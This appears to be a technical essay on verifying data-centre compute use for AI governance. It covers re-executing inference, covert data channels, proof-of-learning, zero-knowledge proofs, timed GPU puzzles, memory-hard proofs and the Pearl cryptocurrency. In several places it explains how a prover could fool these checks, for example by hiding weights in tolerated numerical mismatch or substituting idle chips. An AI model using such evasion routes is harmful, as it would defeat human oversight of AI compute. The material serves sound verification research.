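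However, the bound applies to a share, and 0.1% of 17 billion is still 17 million requests a day. It is also a share of requests, not computation, and a long request can take hundreds of times as much computation as a short one. If the purpose is to account for computation, the inspectors should sample requests in proportion to the computation each one takes.

Re-running the sample takes little computing power. MIRI's paper on exact re-execution, also by Cankaya, gives an example with 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight for each token, re-running them takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three ordinary server processors could do the raw arithmetic in a day, but reproducing an AI chip's rounding exactly would take at least thirty.

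That estimate treats the sample as 50 batches, each a set of 64 requests that the chips process together. If false records tend to cluster in the same batches, checking 50 batches would be closer to making 50 independent checks than 3,200, so the inspectors should take each request from a different batch.

### Why identical requests give different answers

Users who send the same prompt twice often get different answers, partly because the software deliberately picks each token at random, using probabilities the model calculates. Inspectors can reproduce those choices if the prover records the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes how answers can vary even when the software always picks the most probable token.

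The remaining variation comes from rounding. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

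A GPU splits each long sum into parts, adds the parts in parallel and combines the results. The software chooses how to split the sum partly by the number of requests in the batch, which changes with customer demand. Thinking Machines Lab identified this dependence on batch size as the reason one customer's answer can change with the number of other customers. The numerical differences are tiny, but occasionally one reverses the order of two nearly equal candidates for the next token, and the model continues from a different token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the effect especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

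The differences between runs are not truly random. MIRI tested models from several developers on rented Nvidia chips, using two common, unmodified inference programs. When the model, input, chip type, software and batch size were the same, the results matched bit for bit, even on different physical cards. The only exceptions came from code for certain compressed models that adds partial sums in the order they finish. The number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their contents never did.

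The prover can therefore make its answers reproducible by recording the batch size at each step, because the other settings that affect rounding stay fixed while the service runs. Batch size is a single whole number, so recording it adds almost no overhead. Some services read prompts and write answers in the same step, and they must also record the length of each request.

Inspectors don't need the same chips that did the original work. MIRI wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four types of Nvidia GPU round numbers, including the approximations made by the circuits that calculate exponentials. In a test on 4,000 tokens, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values in the attention part of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models.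 MIRI expects that covering them will require no new kinds of arithmetic. It has not tried imitating other makers' chips.

### Deterministic software as an alternative

The prover could instead use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Estimates of what this costs vary widely:

| Source | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | About 20% of speed in matrix multiplication, compared with Nvidia's library |
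| LMSYS | 34.35% for its inference program, against 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version |
| DeepSeek, as cited by MIRI | Minimal for its V4 model |

The middle row comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a report on an open-source program for serving models. People online also cite a figure of 5% for Thinking Machines' production training runs, but this is well below what the company's 2025 post reports for matrix multiplication. DeepSeek's result is more relevant to a large data centre because it comes from a frontier model in commercial service. It suggests that the early losses were due more to unoptimised code than to anything unavoidable.

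Deterministic software has a drawback for compute accounting, though. When rounding depends on batch size, the re-run usually won't match the original if the declared batch size was false. With software that removes this dependence, inspectors lose a way to check how many requests a chip handled at once. MIRI suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding does depend on the properties inspectors care about.

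### How much mismatch is tolerable

If re-runs are inexact, inspectors have to accept small differences, and the results of undeclared work could leave the data centre disguised as them. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer puts the tolerated mismatch in current prototypes at about 1% of output. For a server rack limited to 100 kilobytes a second, that leaves about one kilobyte a second unverified.

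Clymer wants the share below 0.01%, again because of reinforcement learning, where only the most informative attempts at a task are worth sending to the chips that adjust the weights. A developer who can export only one attempt in a hundred might lose little. But in published experiments, results start to degrade when training uses only one attempt in sixteen, and Clymer knows of no method that works with one in ten thousand.

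In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues produced a more precise figure than the 1%. They re-ran answers with the original random seeds and found that a prover could hide less than 0.5% of the information that a token can carry. Each token is chosen from about 152,000 options and so carries at most about 17 bits, which leaves about 0.1 bits per token for hidden data. That is still around fifty times what Clymer would accept. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips at full output would produce 400 million tokens a second, which could hide 40 megabits of data per second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They estimate that faked hardware failures could convey only about a kilobit a day.

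Exact re-execution would close this gap, because any difference would count as a failed check. MIRI's results suggest this is achievable for inference on Nvidia chips, provided the prover avoids the few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Statistical bounds like those Rinberg and colleagues measured are better suited to a first deployment, when inspectors may not yet have a tested emulator for every model and chip in the cluster.

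### Declared training runs

If an agreement allowed some training, inspectors would want to confirm that a declared run took place as described. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method for this called proof-of-learning. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the next copy. The test has to allow for rounding differences, and other researchers soon showed that a forger could exploit that tolerance to produce records that passed with less computation than honest training would take.

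Baker and colleagues propose additional constraints to prevent forgeries. For example, the order of the training data should be verifiably random, so that the developer can't choose it to suit a forged result. Most of the corrections to the weights should differ from one another, and pieces of separate runs should not pass as consecutive parts of one run. Accounting for the cluster's other work also helps, because it leaves a forger with no more computation than the declared run would have used. This rules out forgeries that require more computation than honest training.

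These are proposals, and training is still harder to verify than inference. Some widely used training code adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so re-running it can give slightly different results, although MIRI notes that frontier developers already prefer deterministic versions for stability. Training also creates much more network traffic, because servers inside the data centre send each other corrections to the weights. A verifier would have to tap those faster links or treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, write that no technical means of verifying training exists yet.

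### Zero-knowledge proofs

Peigné and colleagues would fill this gap with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the prover demonstrate that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. For inference, such a proof could show that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the weights secret, so the auditing environment would become unnecessary. Each proof takes a lot of computation, but only a few requests need one. According to figures Cankaya cites, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to bound the share of false declarations at 0.028% with 95% confidence. A model a hundred times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same bound, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model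 size as it did in zkLLM's tests. Both estimates are optimistic for real traffic, where the average request is about 6,000 tokens long. Existing proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly, and most reveal the model's architecture.

### Compartmentalised workloads

Inspectors may not need to know which program ran if they can show that it was too small to be training. Reuter and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. They call a workload compartmentalised if its traffic divides into small input-output pairs and each output takes only limited work to compute from its input. The prover commits in advance to a fixed copy of the weights and software. Each sampled output must then be reproducible from that copy and its paired input, within the limit on computation.

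Ordinary inference fits within such limits. A request of a million tokens is about two megabytes of text, and the answer depends only on that text and the fixed model. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input. Dividing the run into small steps doesn't get around the limit, because each step starts from the weights and working data produced by the previous one. For a very large model, these come to 10 or 20 terabytes, which is millions of times the size of the request. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to pass them.

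The re-runs can take place on the prover's own hardware, because the verifier checks only hashes, sizes and the amount of computation. The prover therefore reveals much less than in Cankaya's auditing environment. But the method depends on the fixed copy not changing. The prover could run attempts at reinforcement learning tasks within the same limits, so the verifier also has to control which models the prover loads and how often.

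Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a related design without re-runs. The design would divide the cluster into small groups of chips, limit each group's traffic to what inference needs, and send each request to a randomly chosen group. This avoids the rounding problem, but it gives inspectors no evidence of which model produced an answer.

### What correct answers leave out

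If re-running every sampled request reproduces the recorded answer to the last bit, the inspectors know that the approved model produced the recorded answers, but not what the chips did between answers. Scher and Thiergart likewise treat re-running as evidence of what some chips were doing, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the capacity.

Cankaya and colleagues state that a tap at the edge of the data centre obstructs the export of results but does not directly prevent hidden work. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep secret communication through radio, power lines and similar routes below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate it. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave the building, but a very small result, such as a page of text, would take under a minute.

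Exact re-runs make the accounting more accurate, but they don't show what the chips did with the rest of their time. A chip that needs only half the day to answer its declared requests will pass every re-run, whatever it computes in the other half.

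## Timed puzzles that reveal whether a chip is busy

One way to learn how much of a chip is free is to give it a demanding puzzle and time the answer. If a puzzle that takes an idle chip ten seconds suddenly takes fifteen, something else was probably using the same circuits. Monfared and colleagues built probes of this kind for GPUs whose firmware and usage counters the verifier doesn't trust. Three of them measure computation, and each loads a different part of the chip. (A fourth tests memory.)

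Each puzzle includes a new random number from the verifier, who checks the answer and how long it took. The verifier sends the next puzzle as soon as an answer comes back, and the chip passes as long as its average time stays below a set limit.

### Searching for a hash

In the simplest probe, thousands of threads on the chip run a search like Hashcash in parallel. As with Hashcash, the verifier needs only one hash to check the result. The hash function, Argon2id, fills about a megabyte of memory for each attempt, so the search occupies the memory system as well as the general-purpose arithmetic units.

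If the chip makes R attempts a second and each succeeds with probability p, the average search takes 1/(Rp) seconds. A competing job that cuts R by a fifth makes the average search a quarter longer.

Monfared and colleagues ran the search on an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre GPU from 2018 with 16 gigabytes of memory. The solving times for 1,000 puzzles followed the exponential distribution that theory predicts. The researchers then solved 300 puzzles with the chip otherwise idle, 300 alongside TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights, about 2 gigabytes of memory) and 300 alongside Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion weights, about 9 gigabytes). The smaller model delayed the answers moderately, and the larger one delayed them more.

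A late answer doesn't prove that another job was running. The search may have been unlucky, the network may have been slow, or the chip may have lowered its clock speed to stay cool.

### How many puzzles it takes to detect a small job

Luck is the easiest of these to quantify. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation is as large as the mean, so a single search time says very little. Averaging n of them shrinks the spread to 1/√n of the mean. If the verifier accepts 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the slowdown has to be about 3.29 times that spread (1.645 for each kind of error). The number of puzzles needed to detect a slowdown of a fraction s is therefore roughly

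n ≈ (3.29/s)².

Detecting a 5% slowdown takes about 4,300 puzzles, or 72 minutes at one puzzle a second, and detecting a 1% slowdown takes about 108,000 puzzles, or 30 hours. Monfared and colleagues suggest using at least about 20 puzzles, but at these error rates, 20 can reliably detect only a job that doubles the average time.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also too high for a large cluster. If inspectors test each of 10,000 honest chips once a day, they will wrongly flag about 500 a day. Reducing false alarms to one in a million, while keeping the miss rate at 5%, takes about 16,400 puzzles per chip.

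With easier puzzles that take a tenth of a second each, the chip could solve 4,300 in about seven minutes. But a few milliseconds of network delay would then be several per cent of each measurement, as large as the slowdown the verifier is looking for. Monfared and colleagues add an allowance for such delays to the time limit. If the allowance is longer than the actual delay, the prover can use the difference for other work.

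Averaging also doesn't remove errors that affect every puzzle equally. A chip that runs 5% slower all afternoon because the room is warm looks much like one running a small hidden job. To tell them apart, the verifier needs a reliable estimate of how fast that chip should run under those conditions.

### Squaring a number a million times

The second probe, a verifiable delay function, removes most of the luck. The verifier supplies a starting number g and a very large number N, the product of two secret primes. The chip squares g, keeps the remainder after dividing by N, and repeats this on the result for T rounds. Each round needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't shorten the chain, and nobody knows a shortcut that works without the two primes.

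With N = 77, g = 4 and T = 3, the chip gets 16, then 25 (the remainder of 256), then 9 (the remainder of 625). Three squarings raise 4 to the power 2³ = 8, so the claim is that 4⁸ leaves remainder 9 when divided by 77.

The verifier can check this without repeating the squarings, using a method from the cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski. Hashing the puzzle gives a prime, say 3. Dividing the exponent, 8, by 3 gives a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 2. The chip sends 4² = 16 as its proof, and the verifier calculates 16³ × 4², which also leaves remainder 9. For a chain of a million squarings, the verifier needs only a few hundred multiplications.

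One chain would leave most of a GPU idle, so Monfared and colleagues ran 256 at once on the T4's general-purpose units, each from its own starting number. A single check covers all of them. Solving times fell in a narrow band and grew almost in proportion to the number of squarings. The team also ran the probe, with about a million squarings per chain, beside TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama 2 that took up about 12 gigabytes. Solving times changed substantially when any model used the same units.

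Suppose, for illustration, that the spread of these times is 1% of the mean. One puzzle would then be enough to detect a 5% slowdown at error rates that would take 4,300 hash searches to achieve, and about eleven puzzles would detect a 1% slowdown. At that precision, changes in clock speed and temperature matter much more than luck.

The drawback is that the delay function's modular squaring doesn't use the tensor cores, where most of a language model's arithmetic runs. Some of the tested models slowed the probe because their software also used the general-purpose units, but a verifier can't count on a hidden job doing the same.

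### Multiplying matrices

The third probe therefore uses the tensor cores. The chip expands the verifier's random number into two n-by-n matrices of random-looking values, A and B. It multiplies them and hashes the product C together with the random number. If the hash is below a target, the chip has solved the puzzle. If not, it derives two new matrices and tries again.

Monfared and colleagues used n = 32,768 on an H100. One matrix product takes 2n³ operations, or about 70 trillion. The chip's tensor cores peak at about a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so each product keeps them busy for at least 0.07 seconds. Checking the result by repeating the multiplication would take another 70 trillion operations, so the verifier instead uses an algorithm that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

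The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Cr. If C is the product of A and B, the two vectors are equal. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the check detects the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the check misses the error.

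A wrong product passes one round with probability at most a half. If an entry of C is wrong, the possible vectors r can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position of that entry's column. Changing r in that position changes the difference between the two sides, so at most one vector in each pair can pass. The probability of passing k rounds with independent vectors is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

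Each round of the check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² elementary multiplications, compared with n³ for the full product. At n = 32,768, one round takes about 11,000 times fewer multiplications than the full product. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which take about 2,200 times fewer but accept a wrong product with a probability of up to 1 in 32. Twenty rounds would reduce this probability to less than one in a million and still take over 500 times fewer multiplications than the full product.

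The check is exact only if the arithmetic is exact. Tensor cores round their results, so an honest prover's two vectors can differ slightly. Monfared and colleagues suggest either accepting small differences or calculating with whole numbers modulo a large prime, which tensor cores are not designed to do. Accepting small differences could let a chip try several slightly different products from one multiplication, but the time a puzzle takes is evidence of many multiplications only if each one gives the chip exactly one chance at the target. A sound version therefore has to define a single correct product, down to the last bit.

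The verifier also needs the whole product to check it. A matrix of this size has about a billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sending it would take twelve hours over a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second, which Clymer considers a feasible limit for a server rack. The checking computer would therefore have to sit next to the chips.

In the H100 tests, solving times again followed an exponential distribution, because the target reintroduces chance. The estimate of 4,300 puzzles for a 5% slowdown therefore also applies here. When the chip also ran language models, larger models caused longer delays, and models that used the tensor cores more heavily slowed the puzzle considerably more.

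### What the probes cost, and what the tests left out

Monfared and colleagues measured overheads over ten-minute runs with language models active throughout. All three compute probes raised power consumption because they keep part of the chip working continuously. They also took up GPU memory that the models could have used. The probes noticeably slowed the models' token output because both shared arithmetic units and memory bandwidth. The memory test hardly affected power or speed, but it reserves a large part of the memory.

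The team did not measure how often the probes would raise false alarms or miss a hidden job, and it left setting pass marks for each type of chip to later work. It rightly describes the timings as statistical signals of activity rather than cryptographic proof of what a chip executed. The competing jobs were ordinary language models that were not set up to avoid detection, and the team notes that any real protocol would have to account for a prover who adapts.

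Monfared and colleagues point out that solving times may also show the verifier the rough pattern of a customer's workload, which the prover would rather keep private. Adding random delays would hide the pattern, but the verifier would then need more puzzles to detect anything else.

### Memory-hard proofs of work

A hash search is evidence of what a GPU is doing only if the GPU is the sensible machine to run it on, and for ordinary hash puzzles it isn't. *Provably Memory-Hard Proofs of Work With Memory-Easy Verification* (Blocki and Smearsoll, 2025) notes that custom hardware often generates proofs at a cost several orders of magnitude lower than a personal computer does. A prover could keep a small rack of custom machines to answer the puzzles while the GPUs did something else.

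Memory-hard functions are meant to remove this advantage. Computing one requires holding a lot of data in memory for a long time, and memory costs roughly the same whatever chip it is attached to. One such function, Argon2id, fills memory with blocks, each computed from earlier ones. *Argon2* (2021), a draft of its specification, says that those earlier blocks are chosen by a fixed pattern for the first half of the first pass and based on the data after that. The protection depends on the amount of memory used. The T4 tests used a megabyte per attempt, which fits in the fast cache of many ordinary processors, so a serious version would need more.

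Raising the memory requirement makes checking harder, since the verifier has to fill the same memory to recompute the hash. Cryptographers have therefore looked for puzzles that need a lot of memory to solve but very little to check. Biryukov and Khovratovich, in *Equihash*, described previous attempts as "slow or broken". In 2016 they proposed Merkle Tree Proofs, in which the prover fills a large memory with linked blocks and commits to all of them with one hash at the top of a tree of hashes. That hash determines a few random blocks for the prover to reveal, and the verifier checks only those.

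The designers gave no formal security proof, and in 2017 Dinur and Nadler broke the scheme. The proposed version was supposed to need two gigabytes of memory, but their attack used less than one megabyte while doing about 170 times as much computation. The attack worked because the data determined which blocks depended on which, so a few planted blocks could change the whole structure, and a spot check would probably miss them.

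In *Memory-Hard Proofs of Work*, Blocki and Smearsoll (2025) proved that the design is sound if the pattern of links is fixed in advance and is sufficiently "depth-robust", meaning that removing many blocks still leaves long chains of dependent blocks. They measure effort by cumulative memory cost, which is the amount of data held at each step, added up over all the steps. An honest prover who fills N blocks one at a time holds one block, then two, and so on up to N, for a total of about N²/2. With a suitable pattern called DRSample, any prover who produces a valid proof must, except with negligible probability, incur a cumulative memory cost at least on the order of N²/log N. The proof's length and the time to check it grow only as a power of log N.

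Proof length depends on the memory access pattern. Blocki and Smearsoll showed that proofs in this framework must be much longer for Argon2i, the variant of Argon2 whose pattern is fixed throughout, with length growing at least about as fast as N^0.32.

This repairs the earlier design, but the guarantee is too loose for compute accounting. For two gigabytes in one-kilobyte blocks, N is about two million and log N is 21. Even if the unstated constant in the theorem were 1, a cheating prover's cumulative cost might be only about a tenth of the honest prover's. Using half the memory for twice the time also gives the same cumulative cost, so a valid proof doesn't establish that the memory was ever full. The theorem assumes a perfectly random hash function, and it doesn't cover the T4 probe, which uses a different function and a different method of checking.

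### Conditions for a sound probe

An answer is evidence only if it came from the chip under test, and timing alone can't ensure this. The puzzle's random number is a few bytes long and can cross a continent and back in a fraction of a second, so a puzzle that takes several seconds leaves time for another machine to help. Monfared and colleagues choose puzzles that other types of hardware solve slowly, but their threat model allows answers from another GPU of the same model. In a data centre with thousands of identical chips, an idle chip could then solve the puzzle in place of a busy one. To prevent this, the verifier would have to test every chip at the same moment and limit traffic with machines outside the test.

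The prover can also get help from within the same server. *Notes on software-based compute-usage verification* discusses a related scheme in which timed questions follow one another so closely that the prover has time for little else. The note raises the concern that the server's CPU could do part of the calculation, and recommends matrix multiplication for this reason. By its rounded figures for an H100 server, the CPU is about a thirtieth as fast as the GPU's general-purpose units, but only about a three-thousandth as fast as the GPU's tensor cores. The CPU's help would therefore matter for a tight proof based on ordinary arithmetic but would be negligible for one based on matrix multiplication.

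The verifier's reference time must also be close to the best that anyone can achieve, for the same reason that inspectors need to know how fast the prover's inference software is. For the delay function, the prover must not know the two primes, because knowing them would let it skip almost all the squarings. For matrices, the verifier has to allow for methods such as Strassen's 1969 algorithm, which replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven. In principle, each application saves an eighth of the work, although extra additions and memory traffic reduce the gain on real chips. The saving from one application could still exceed the 5% that Clymer's target leaves unaccounted for.

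*Notes on software-based compute-usage verification* describes a scheme that reports a prover who takes more than twice as long as an honest chip would. This limit avoids false alarms, but if the next question came only when the limit expired, the chip could spend up to half its time on other work. Keeping that free time below 5% requires a limit only about 5% above the time an honest chip needs, and an honest chip would have to meet it consistently.

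### Puzzles use up what they measure

Even a probe that met all these conditions would take chip time from the workload it is supposed to protect. Puzzles that keep a chip fully occupied let the verifier know that nothing else is running, but they also stop the chip from serving customers. If the puzzles run for 1% of the time, the chip can do its normal work, but the verifier learns only about that 1%.

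A declared workload delays puzzles that run beside it, as happened in the T4 and H100 tests. Suppose the approved model normally slows the puzzle to 60% of its full rate, and inspectors measure 60%. The chip could be running the approved model, but it could equally be running any other program that puts the same load on the same circuits. The measurement also doesn't distinguish training from inference.

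Inspectors could combine the two kinds of evidence. Re-execution would show how much arithmetic the declared requests took, and puzzles would occupy the remaining capacity. On a chip where inference uses 30% of the tensor cores' capacity, matrix puzzles would have to use another 65% to reach the 95% target. Large matrices suit this purpose in principle, because the chip can reuse each number many times after fetching it, while inference is often limited by memory speed. But puzzles would then make up more than two-thirds of the chip's arithmetic, consuming electricity and producing nothing useful. The measured losses in speed also suggest that the puzzles would not stay within the idle capacity. Both problems would shrink if the approved model's own matrix multiplications could serve as the puzzle.

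## Using the AI workload itself as the proof of work

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. If these multiplications could serve as the proof of work, the chips would not have to stop serving customers to solve puzzles. But the prover chooses the matrices, so a dishonest prover could pick ones that are trivial to multiply, such as matrices full of zeros, or submit a product it had calculated earlier.

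Solving hash puzzles separately from running the model doesn't prove that the model ran. If the puzzles take as much work as the model, a cheat can skip the model and produce equally good evidence with half the work. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, set a stricter standard. As the matrices being multiplied grow, the extra work needed for the proof should shrink towards zero as a share of the total, and nobody should be able to produce valid proofs with noticeably less work than an honest prover. Their protocol, cuPOW, adds random noise to the matrices before multiplying them, then removes its effect from the result.

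### Noise that is cheap to remove

Suppose the prover needs the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. The verifier publishes a fresh random seed. The prover hashes the seed together with A and B, expands the hash into two noise matrices, E and F, and computes (A + E)(B + F). Because the noise depends on the seed, the prover can't do this multiplication in advance. The prover then subtracts AF + E(B + F) from the result to recover AB.

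If every entry of E and F were independently random, this correction would take two more full multiplications, so an honest prover would do three while a cheat with no use for AB would do one. Komargodski and colleagues therefore make E the product of a tall, thin matrix (n by r) and a short, wide one (r by n), with r much smaller than n, and build F the same way. Multiplying by E then means multiplying by these two smaller matrices in turn. Each step takes about n²r elementary multiplications, compared with n³ for a full multiplication.

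For example, let n = 2 and r = 1. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), so that AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Let E be the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 1), and F the column (1, 1) times the row (1, 2). The noisy matrix A + E then has the rows (2, 3) and (5, 6), B + F has the rows (6, 8) and (8, 10), and their product has the rows (36, 46) and (78, 100).

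To find AF, the prover multiplies A by F's column, which gives (3, 7), and then multiplies the result by F's row, which gives the rows (3, 6) and (7, 14). Similarly, E's row times the noisy B is (14, 18), and E's column times that row gives the rows (14, 18) and (28, 36). Subtracting both matrices from the noisy product leaves AB, whose rows are (19, 22) and (43, 50).

### A proof from the running totals

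Noise this simple also lets a cheater avoid work. If A and B are all zeros, only EF is left to compute, which takes little computation because its factors are thin. The final product is therefore poor evidence of work, so Komargodski and colleagues derive the proof from the intermediate steps.

The standard method divides each matrix into r-by-r blocks and builds up each block of the product as a running total. In the example, the blocks are single numbers. The top-left entry starts as 2 × 6 = 12 and becomes 36 when the prover adds 3 × 8. The other entries go from 16 to 46, from 30 to 78 and from 40 to 100. These eight running totals are the transcript of the multiplication. In general, a transcript has (n/r)³ blocks. Even if A and B are zero, each r-by-r block of noise looks completely random on its own, so every new running total seems to require multiplying two random blocks.

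In the basic protocol, the prover hashes the whole transcript and the verifier repeats the multiplication to check the hash. Komargodski and colleagues also describe a version that hashes each running total separately and treats each hash as a lottery ticket, which wins if it falls below a target. To check a win, the verifier needs only one strip of each matrix. With n = 32,768 and r = 128, a strip contains about 4 million numbers, compared with a billion in the full matrix. (Freivalds' check can't replace this step, because it confirms only the final product.)

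Larger multiplications produce more tickets, so inspectors can estimate how much work the prover did from the number of wins. If they expect 10,000 wins a day, luck typically shifts the count by about 1%.

### How much extra work the noise takes

Creating and removing the noise takes six thin multiplications, or about 6n²r elementary steps. That is 6r/n of the steps in the main product, or 2.3% when n = 32,768 and r = 128, not counting the hashing.

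The matrices in inference are often much narrower. When a chip generates answers, one dimension of the multiplication is the number of customers it serves at once. For an m-by-k matrix times a k-by-n matrix, the extra fraction is

2r(1/m + 1/k + 1/n).

With 128 customers, k = n = 8,192 and r reduced to 16, this comes to 26%. Some of the extra arithmetic could run on units that would otherwise be idle while waiting for data from memory, but no customer wants that work. Reading long prompts suits the protocol better, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together.

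Komargodski and colleagues also sketch a scheme that rotates the two matrices in opposite ways, so that the noise cancels out and doesn't have to be removed. It works only for matrices of high rank (roughly, ones without much redundancy), and the prover would have to prove that its matrices qualify.

### An assumption too loose for inspectors

The protocol's security depends on the unproven assumption that no algorithm can compute all the running totals for two random matrices of rank r substantially faster than the best general method. The blocks of noise are related because they all come from the same thin matrices, but exploiting those relations appears to require solving large systems of linear equations, which Komargodski and colleagues conjecture is as hard as multiplying the matrices. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) still present the protocol's security as a conjecture in the conference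 version of the paper.

Even if the assumption is true, it concerns only how the work grows with matrix size. An algorithm that took half as long at every size would be consistent with the assumption but would leave half of a supposedly full cluster free. The 2025 paper mentions a stricter definition, under which a prover who does half the work can expect only half the wins. Inspectors who want to account for 95% of capacity would need a guarantee of that kind, measured on real chips and accurate to a few per cent.

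The proof also covers only matrix multiplication. Komargodski and colleagues estimate from their own benchmarks that matrix multiplication makes up at least 50%, and often 70–80%, of the computational load in training neural networks. Inspectors would have to account for the remaining steps another way.

### Pearl's test in practice

Pearl, a cryptocurrency based on cuPOW, uses the protocol at a large scale. *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026), an assessment from a mining-industry company, reports that the network opened on 27 April 2026 and that Weinstein is co-founder and chief executive of Pearl Research Labs, the company behind it. In May, the cloud provider Together AI began offering a version of the open model Gemma 4 at a discount of over 25%, and it expected the value of the coins to offset the discount. Weinstein said in Together AI's announcement that every GPU cycle used for training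 or inference could produce coins "at no additional cost".

Pearl's miners multiply matrices of whole numbers between −64 and 64. The network checks that the numbers are in this range, that they match the miner's commitment, and that the winning block is correct, but not where the matrices came from.

Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, investigated what the miners were multiplying. On 30 and 31 May, Basu collected data on 8,012 machines in AlphaPool, a group of miners with about 21% of the network's computing power. All the machines had hardware that could run AI models. Basu found 4,803 identifiable strings in the dominant mining program, all related to mining and none associated with AI software. The program used only 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory while running, much less than a large model's weights would need. Basu also wrote a mining program that multiplied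 random matrices, and the pool accepted 44 of its proofs.

Basu concluded that the network produced no useful AI computation, although it had the computing power of about 320,000 Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and consumed an estimated 112 megawatts. Basu extrapolated these totals from the network's overall speed, assuming 350 watts per card. Basu acknowledges that the search is not conclusive, because a program's text can be hidden or removed. The sample also covered only the 15 largest miners in one pool. Philpot mentions an official Pearl pool that accepts only H100 and H200 data-centre chips, where the mix of work could be different.

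The conclusion that none of the work was useful also depends on how one classifies Together AI's service. Basu argues that the company runs the model on its own GPUs, separately from the mining network, and uses income from the coins to lower the price, but Together AI says the proofs come from the model's own multiplications. Basu reports no measurements of its servers that could settle this. Philpot accepts that the service combines mining with paid inference, but thinks the overwhelming majority of Pearl's mining produces nothing anyone pays for. The study is strong evidence that useful work was rare, but weaker evidence that there was none.

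Pearl Research Labs does not appear to have replied directly to the study. Its founders' paper had always stated that miners choose their own matrices, and Basu describes the gap as a documented property of the design, not a security flaw. The company's position seems unchanged. Basis Desk's *Pearl Unveils AI Proof-of-Useful-Work Blockchain* (2026), an AI-generated news report from 24 November, describes a Pearl white paper that again offers data centres rewards for their AI workloads. The hosts of Blockworks' podcast episode *Pearl Debate*, from autumn 2026, were still discussing whether Pearl did real AI work. No one seems to have published a second measurement of the network.

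Miners have a financial reason not to run the AI model. Basu estimates that running a model alongside the mining program would reduce mining speed by 10–30%, and at June prices, mining on a rented RTX 3090 already earned about 1% less than it cost.

### Proving work, binding it to a job and showing demand

Pearl's proofs can be valid even though the work is useless, because showing that a computation happened is different from showing what it was for. Demirel (2026), in *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work*, distinguishes three properties that a receipt for computation might have:

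| Property | What the receipt shows |
|---|---|
| Work soundness | Somebody did the computation |
| Job binding | The computation belonged to a particular job |
| Demand exogeneity | Somebody independent of the worker wanted the job |

A miner who multiplies random matrices can show only work soundness. One who runs a real model on invented prompts could also show job binding, but not independent demand. Demirel proves that a blockchain can't establish independent demand from its own records if participants can create pseudonyms freely. A group could pose as both customers and workers, and any payments would stay within the group. Demirel's remedy is an unrecoverable tax on every payment, so that faking demand at least costs something.

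Inspectors need job binding because without it, a forbidden training run would generate valid proofs. cuPOW accepts any matrices, and Together AI's announcement includes the multiplications done in training. Inspectors who accepted such proofs would count the violation as legitimate work. In this respect, unbound useful work is worse than a wasteful puzzle, which takes up computing time that training would need.

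Whether prompts come from real customers matters less for verifying an agreement than for a blockchain. If the prover runs the approved model on prompts that no customer sent, it wastes electricity but doesn't adjust any weights. The exception is reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts at a developer's own prompts can help train another model. An agreement could require customers to identify themselves, which would give inspectors evidence that an anonymous blockchain lacks.

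### Committed weights and recorded requests

Basu considers several ways to tie the matrices to a real job. A statistical test could distinguish uniformly random numbers from a model's weights, which cluster around zero, but random numbers can also be generated to cluster around zero. A sound check therefore has to establish where the matrices came from.

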